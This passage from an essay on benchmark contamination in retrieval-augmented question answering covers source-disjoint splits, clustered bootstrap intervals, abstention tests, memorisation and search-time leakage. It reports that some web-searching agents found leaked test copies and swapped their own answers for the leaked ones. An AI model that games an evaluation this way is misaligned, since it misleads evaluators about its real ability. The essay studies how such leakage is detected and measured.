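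The near-duplicate queries came with documents from another collection, so they created question overlap without source overlap. The test queries came with documents from the test collection and created both. Using the test queries instead of the near-duplicates raised monoT5's score by 0.021 on Robust04 and 0.026 on Common Core 2017, and lowered it by 0.003 on Common Core 2018. These differences are a rough upper estimate of the effect of shared documents, because an exact copy of a query should also help more than a paraphrase. The models could only reorder BM25's results, so the differences are weak evidence about a retriever that searches the whole index.

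### Why the effect is sometimes small

Shared sources matter little if knowing the source reveals little about the answer. Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, trained models to recognise 11 types of contradiction in short financial passages. Language models wrote 970 consistent passages and then inserted contradictions to make 5,940 training and test items, about six versions of each passage.

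The ordinary split put 30% of the items in the test set. If every passage had six versions, more than 99% of test items would have another version of their passage in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation that kept all versions of a passage on the same side of the split. Accuracy did not drop much, but one method's advantage disappeared.

A likely reason is that the answer depends on the inserted contradiction, while the passage around it stays mostly the same. A model that remembers the passage still has to find the contradiction. In MuSiQue's random split, by contrast, a model could often guess the answer from the paragraphs without reading the question.

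Inflation is also small when few test questions were seen, even if accuracy on those questions rises a lot. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the overlap was 0.6% of test items in one area of biology, and 10.1% and 53.2% in two others. If having seen the target measurement raised accuracy on those items by 20 points, the inflation would be 0.1 points in the first area, 2 in the second and 10.6 in the third. A single estimate for the whole benchmark would be wrong for all three, so evaluators should calculate inflation separately wherever overlap rates differ this much.

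### Confidence intervals that resample whole sources

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every question as independent, but results on questions about the same page tend to be correlated.

Take the 693 unseen development questions in Huang and colleagues' search-agent data, and suppose an agent answers 40% of them correctly. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of

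$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{693}} = 0.0186$$

and a 95% interval of 36.4% to 43.6%.

Now suppose that the questions fall into groups of about five that share a source, and that results within a group have a correlation *ρ* of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

where *m* is the number of questions per group. The standard error becomes 0.0186 × √2.2, or 0.0276, and the interval widens to 34.6% to 45.4%. The 693 questions provide about as much information as 315 independent ones.

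In practice, the evaluator doesn't need to know *ρ*. A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results, accounts for it automatically if it draws whole groups:

1. Put all questions that share a source into one group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some groups will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from all the questions in the drawn groups.
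4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To get an interval for a difference of gaps, the evaluator repeatedly draws seen and unseen groups separately and recalculates the whole formula for each draw, using the same draw for the system and the control. Sharing the draw usually gives a narrower interval because many of the same questions are hard for both.

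This method needs at least about 30 groups, because with fewer the interval is usually too narrow. The interval also means very little if a hub page has joined most of the questions into one group. Grouping by the page with the final answer is a workable compromise, but it ignores the other links.

NCI's difference of gaps on NQ320K is 18.5 points, with a margin of 3.6 points either way if every question and both systems' errors are independent. Its inflation would then lie between about 12 and 17 points. The 3.4-point estimate for Dense Passage Retrieval has almost the same margin, so it is compatible with no inflation. Accounting for shared pages would widen these intervals, and calculating them from paired results would probably narrow them.

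### When the ranking changes

People often use a benchmark to choose between systems, so score inflation matters most to them when it changes the ranking. If every system gained the same number of points from shared sources, all the scores would be too high, but the ranking would still be right.

On NQ320K, the systems gained very different amounts from shared sources. Of the eight retrievers in the first table, GTR-base ranks fifth on all questions but ties with DOGR for first on the unseen ones. GENRE drops from sixth to last, well below BM25.

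Two systems can also change order by chance. GLEN beats PDMR by 1.5 points on the full test but trails it by 1.4 on unseen questions. With 1,755 unseen questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 3.3 points if their errors are independent, so the reversal alone isn't evidence that PDMR is better on unseen questions. GTR-base's 7.4-point lead over NCI on unseen questions is well outside that margin. Evaluators can test a difference directly with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions and counts how often each system comes out ahead.

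Fröbe and colleagues found that small effects from leakage can reorder systems with close scores. Without leaked queries, KNRM scored 0.194 on Robust04 and Duet scored 0.201. Training with near-duplicate queries raised KNRM's score to 0.214, which would put it ahead of a Duet model trained on clean data. A comparison between two systems is therefore unreliable if only one had access to the overlapping material, even when the average effect of overlap is small.

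A reliable change in ranking still doesn't prove that shared sources caused it, because the unseen questions may suit one system better. GTR-base was also trained on more annotated retrieval data than most of the other systems, and some of that data might cover NQ320K's "unseen" pages. Retraining both systems without the shared sources and scoring them on the same questions would separate these explanations. Until then, the unseen ranking is the better guide for choosing a system for new pages, while the full ranking is reasonable if users will keep asking about the training pages.

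## What a source-disjoint test still leaves open

A source-disjoint slice keeps the test pages out of training but normally leaves them in the index. Shin (2026), in *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, argues that leaving them there is also a problem. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) Developers often write test questions from documents already in the index. Every question then has a matching document, and Shin considers the resulting scores "inflated by construction". Among the teams Shin had worked with, the share of test questions with a source in the index was often 100%.

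Shin argues that overlap between the index and the test set affects the test in the same way as overlap between the training and test sets, even though a system only looks things up in its index, whereas training changes its weights. This is because the overlap guarantees that the relevant information is available, and users will not always have that guarantee.

### Removing a page tests something else

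If the paragraph about John Wilkes Booth's curls is removed, a system that answers only from its documents cannot name the reporter who admired them. Its only correct response is to abstain, or decline to answer. If accuracy falls from 70% to 5% when the documents are removed, the documents contribute 65 percentage points. Those points are not inflation, because the system is meant to use its documents and users will get the same benefit whenever the documents are available.

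Shin is right about a separate problem, which is that users also ask questions the collection cannot answer. A test without such questions doesn't show whether a system declines when it should. Suppose two systems each answer 87% of answerable questions correctly, and one user question in five has no answer in the collection. The first system declines 90% of those and the second never declines. The first then responds correctly to 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 90 = 87.6% of all questions and the second to 69.6%, but both score 87% on a test with only answerable questions.

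Shin suggests removing about 20% of the source documents and writing questions only from the removed ones. It is sound to use these questions, as Shin does, to check that the system declines to answer. But Shin also treats a fall in faithfulness (how closely answers stick to the retrieved text) on them as a measure of inflation, which is unsound.

An evaluator can measure both effects by varying training and the index separately. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

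| | Page in the index | Page removed from the index |
|---|---|---|
| Page used in training | 70% correct | 15% correct, 60% declined, 25% wrong |
| Page not used in training | 64% correct | 4% correct, 86% declined, 10% wrong |

If the questions in both rows are equally hard, training on the pages inflated the score by 6 points. The right-hand column shows how often the system answers from memory and how often it invents an answer when it should decline.

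Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, ran the index half of this comparison on an assistant that searches a research group's own papers. They asked the same questions with the source paper in the collection and with it removed. Of the questions the assistant had answered correctly with the paper, it declined about nine in ten without it when running on either of two Qwen models, and eight in ten on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Using only those questions is a good choice, because the assistant had shown that it could find and use the paper. The researchers also had to block outside network access, because an assistant that could fetch the missing paper from the web would no longer be tested on abstention.

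A model's memory can also distort a test that removes the evidence. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removes the supporting passages for 400 questions per dataset and counts refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. Its new search method raised the average refusal rate from 76.7% to 82.8% and lowered the rate of wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3%. If these three categories cover every response, about one in ten responses was still correct. Some of those may be lucky guesses, but counting them as failures to abstain would mix up two different faults.

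What replaces the missing passage also matters. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses five passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lack the answer. This is much closer to a real failed search than an empty result is. The paper also tests a harsher condition, in which the right passage stays but contains a plausible wrong answer. A system can detect that error only if it has memorized the right answer or can compare the passage with another, so this condition is a poor substitute for removing the passage.

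These tests need no retraining, but they do need more than the 10 to 20 unanswerable questions that Shin proposes as a first check. If a system declines 18 of 20, its true refusal rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Systems also sometimes decline a question and then answer it in the same response. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts these hedged responses in a separate category.

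### Held out of training, kept in the index

A study of perovskites, a family of materials used in solar cells, shows how to keep test sources in the index without training on them. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization*, collected 4,532 articles and indexed all of them, but used only 4,035 for training and held out the other 497. They also removed training text that revealed the main conclusions of the held-out articles, including text from other papers that cited them. Matching addresses would have missed the text from those citing papers.

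The test has 800 questions. Retrieval added little, even though the system's shortlist of 40 articles included the question's source article 91% of the time. The model scored 87.6 out of 100 with no documents and 89.1 when it used retrieved evidence to revise parts of its answer. When it wrote a new answer from the same evidence, the overall score rose by only 0.2 points. About a quarter of the answers improved by at least five points, and almost as many got worse by at least that much.

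This result is good evidence against the "by construction" claim. A source in the index makes an answer available, but the system still has to find it and use it well. The result would probably be different for simple factual questions. The questions tested here ask for explanations and choices of experiment, and the model already did well on them without documents.

Chen and colleagues also wrote questions about ten studies that appeared after they had finished collecting articles, and withheld the studies themselves. Answering was still the right response, because the questions supplied observations to reason from and the index held related work. Removing a source therefore tests abstention only when nothing else in the prompt or the index supports an answer. When the questions came with experimental details, the system with retrieval scored 88.2, the same model without retrieval 87.2,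 and human experts 85.5. Ten studies are too few to say much about the one-point difference between the model's scores with and without retrieval.

### When the test should use the training pages

Suppose a company trains a support assistant on questions about its 300 product manuals, and the assistant will only ever answer from those manuals. A source-disjoint test would hold out some manuals and measure how well the assistant answers questions about unfamiliar ones, which its users will never need. The right test uses new questions about the same manuals. The assistant's familiarity with the manuals will help customers too, so there is no reason to remove its effect from the score.

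A source-disjoint test still has to exclude repeated and paraphrased questions. If possible, its questions should come from customers, because people who write questions while looking at a passage tend to borrow its wording, which makes the passage easier to find.

The claim changes if the company tells customers they can upload their own manuals, or if it releases new products every month. The score on familiar manuals is then weak evidence of how well the system will do on new ones. The table gives the test that fits each claim.

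| Claim | Test pages used in training? | Test pages in the index? |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers new questions about its current collection | Yes | Yes |
| The system will answer questions about pages added later | No | Yes |
| The system declines when the collection has no answer | As in normal use | No |

Many systems will answer questions about both pages seen in training and new ones, so they need a separate score for each. If 90% of questions will concern pages seen in training, and the system scores 62% on those and 57% on new ones, the expected score is 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 57 = 61.5%.

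A collection that looks fixed may still change, which makes its same-source score out of date. Fischer and colleagues supply their test suite with the software so that each research group can rerun it on its own papers after any change. Shin recommends storing a hash of the whole collection with every score, so that readers can check whether two scores came from the same documents. In February 2026, Shin reviewed seven evaluation tools and found none that could report which documents had been in the index during a test. Hashing a few thousand documents takes very little computation, but a hash of the source documents stays the same if someone splits them into different passages.

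### Leaks that a clean split does not remove

A claim about new pages needs a source-disjoint test, but the split covers only the training data that the evaluator can see and only the documents in a fixed index. Test material can still reach the system in other ways:

| Leak | Check | Main cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model read the pages in pretraining | Ask the questions with no documents | One more run of the test | Facts that the model recalls only with a hint from the documents |
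| Training data contains rewritten copies | Search by embedding, then judge the closest pairs | Embedding the training data and judging up to 100 pairs per question | Anything in data that the developer keeps private |
| A live search finds the test question and answer | Search the logs for the question's text, then block those sites and rerun | Complete logs and a second run of the affected questions | Reworded copies |
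| A live search finds the question's original source | Compare page identifiers with the logs | A recorded source for every question | Copies of the source under other identifiers |

### Pages the base model has already read

Most systems start from a language model pretrained on much of the public web. A split of Natural Questions can keep the Booth page out of the fine-tuning data, but the page was almost certainly in the base model's pretraining data. Comparing scores on seen and unseen questions will not detect this, because pretraining can raise both.

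Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured the problem by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash benchmark questions without documents. They used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and QASC, whose questions combine several facts. They report accuracy from 31% to 78%, although their detailed results go up to 82%, for Claude on QASC.

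Their remedy, SeedRG, turns each question into one about invented things:

1. A language model extracts a graph of the people, places and things in the question and its documents, and of the relations between them.
2. It replaces each one with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as a band with another band, in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. The program extracts the graph again and discards the question if its structure has changed.
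4. It asks the new question three times without documents, and starts over if any response contains the answer.

One original question asks for the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer. In the new version the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the singer is Galician-Welsh instead of Italian-Scottish.

Accuracy without documents fell to between 1% and 17%. The highest figures are for QASC, an eight-option multiple-choice dataset where guessing would give 12.5%. SeedRG therefore removed nearly all of the advantage from memory.

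It is less clear whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones. With the correct documents supplied, GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 83.8% to 43.2%, a larger drop than the loss of memorized answers should cause. GPT-5 answered half of the original questions correctly without documents, so the documents must have supplied the other 33.8 points, which is 68% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. If it used the documents equally well for every question, it should have scored about 68% on the new version. The 25-point shortfall suggests that replacing the names made some questions harder, or broke them. The same estimate for 2WikiMultihopQA is 54%, close to GPT-5's actual 57%, so the problem may be worse in some datasets than others.

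Liu and colleagues also say that SeedRG reveals differences between retrieval systems that the original benchmarks hide. Their results support this on HotpotQA, where the gap between the best and worst of four systems grew from 3 to 18 points with GPT-5. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gap shrank with all three models, from 19 to 10 points with GPT-5. These tests had only 74 and 70 questions, so each score has a margin of error of around 10 points.

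A simpler remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without documents. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents use long case files, describes giving all 1,604 of its questions to three models without documents and removing the 190 that at least two answered correctly. This took only 4,812 model calls. But the filtering itself lowers these models' no-document scores on the remaining 1,414 questions, so those scores are not a fair estimate of how much memory still helps. A model that wasn't used in the filtering would give a better estimate.

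The cleanest option is to test on pages written after the base model's training data ends. This costs the most because people have to write new questions about those pages, and the pages stay clean only until developers train the next model.

### Rewritten copies in the training data

A training set can also contain the substance of a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such copies in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and in all of its fine-tuning data. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 77.5% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming competition tasks. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, appeared word for word.

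To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. The rewrites kept each mystery's logic but changed its story. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 85.8% on the mysteries with a rewritten version in training, and to 86.2% on the other half. An evaluator who compared only seen with unseen questions would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that the training data had no effect. Accuracy on True Detective, a different set of mysteries, stayed close to its original 28%, so the model had mostly learned to do well on MuSR. A second benchmark of the same kind is therefore a useful check, and it requires only one more test run.

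The effect was less consistent in a more realistic mixture, where 500 of the 10,000 training examples were rewritten mysteries. Compared with training on clean data, the mixture raised Olmo 3's accuracy by 15.2 points on the seen half and 5.6 points on the unseen half. It raised another model, Qwen3, by 17.6 points on the seen half but lowered it by 7.2 points on the unseen half. The gains on the seen half are large enough to be convincing even with only 125 mysteries in each half, but the changes on the unseen half are smaller and in opposite directions, so they are not convincing.

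These were coding and reasoning tasks, and the effect could be larger or smaller in retrieval-grounded question answering. Rewritten copies are probably common in that setting, since many websites paraphrase Wikipedia articles.

Finding such copies takes a lot of work. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match to each, and for 77.5% when they checked the closest 100. Checking 100 matches per question for a 1,000-question test requires 100,000 judgements for each training dataset, in addition to embedding the data. This search is impossible if the developer does not publish the training data, in which case the no-document test and newly written pages are the best substitutes.

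### Searches that find the test itself

Agents that search the live web have no fixed index, and many benchmarks are online with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, about 1% in the factual test SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in the science test GPQA. In some logs, the agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

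They then blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the full score on Humanity's Last Exam. The design is strong because it compares each question with itself, but half a point probably understates the effect of copies across the whole web. The check only looked for the benchmark's name in Hugging Face addresses, so it would have missed any copies on blogs or exam sites.

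Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked more widely for contamination on six medical benchmarks. They checked for suspicious web addresses, measured the longest run of text shared by the question and each page, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams.

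Their estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4% is much weaker evidence than these counts. It matches the result on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions whose searches returned no suspicious addresses. A four-point difference on so few questions could easily be chance. The same calculation for MedQA gives −1.5 points, perhaps because agents search harder on difficult questions and so find more suspicious pages. Blocking the pages and rerunning the questions, as Han and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

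### Finding the test item or finding its source

Some search results are related to the test without being copies of it. In *CLEAR*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) separate two cases when evaluating a medical question-answering system. *Direct benchmark-item leakage* means that the system retrieved the test question itself, with its answer or answer options. They looked for exact runs of the question's text, close matches to the question, and word-for-word copies of the options or reference answer. *Upstream-source retrieval* means that the system retrieved the article used to write the question. They identified these articles by title or by PubMed or PMC number.

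They audited every search log by hand and found no test items. The sources turned up often in two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test item found | Original source found |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, NEJM-QA and HealthBench | 0% | 0% |
| PubMedQA | 0% | 42% to 43% |
| MedRBench, diagnosis | 0% | 60% to 63% |
| MedRBench, treatment | 0% | 75% to 78% |

The zero for MedQA applies only to this system and its search tool. On the same 1,273 questions, Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to 34. Each new agent therefore needs its own audit. Reading all 9,762 logs in the table would take about 160 hours at one minute per log. A program can do most of the screening if people read the logs it flags and a sample of the rest.

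The two studies disagree about whether finding the source is a fault. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* counts finding the original article as contamination, because it can shorten the reasoning that the question was meant to test. Wang, Zhao and Chen consider finding it the expected behaviour of a good search system. Much like in the dispute over the index, the answer depends on the claim being made.

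PubMedQA questions are about what a paper found, so the paper's abstract is the evidence a user would want. A keyword search that found the source abstract for 55% of the questions raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 82.0%. MedRBench tests diagnosis and treatment on cases taken from published case reports. Such a report normally states the diagnosis, and a doctor with a new patient will not have a published report about that patient. Wang, Zhao and Chen's system raised the overall MedRBench score from 71.3 to 82.4 with the model o3-mini. Some of that gain may come from retrieving the case's own report. Rerunning the test with each case's own report blocked would show how much.

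A date filter can help separate copies of a test from its sources, since the sources are older than the test. Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without any search, so the agents were also finding useful older material. The filter relies on the dates that websites report and may let through undated pages. It also removes newer pages unrelated to the test, so the drop in scores may not be due to leakage alone.
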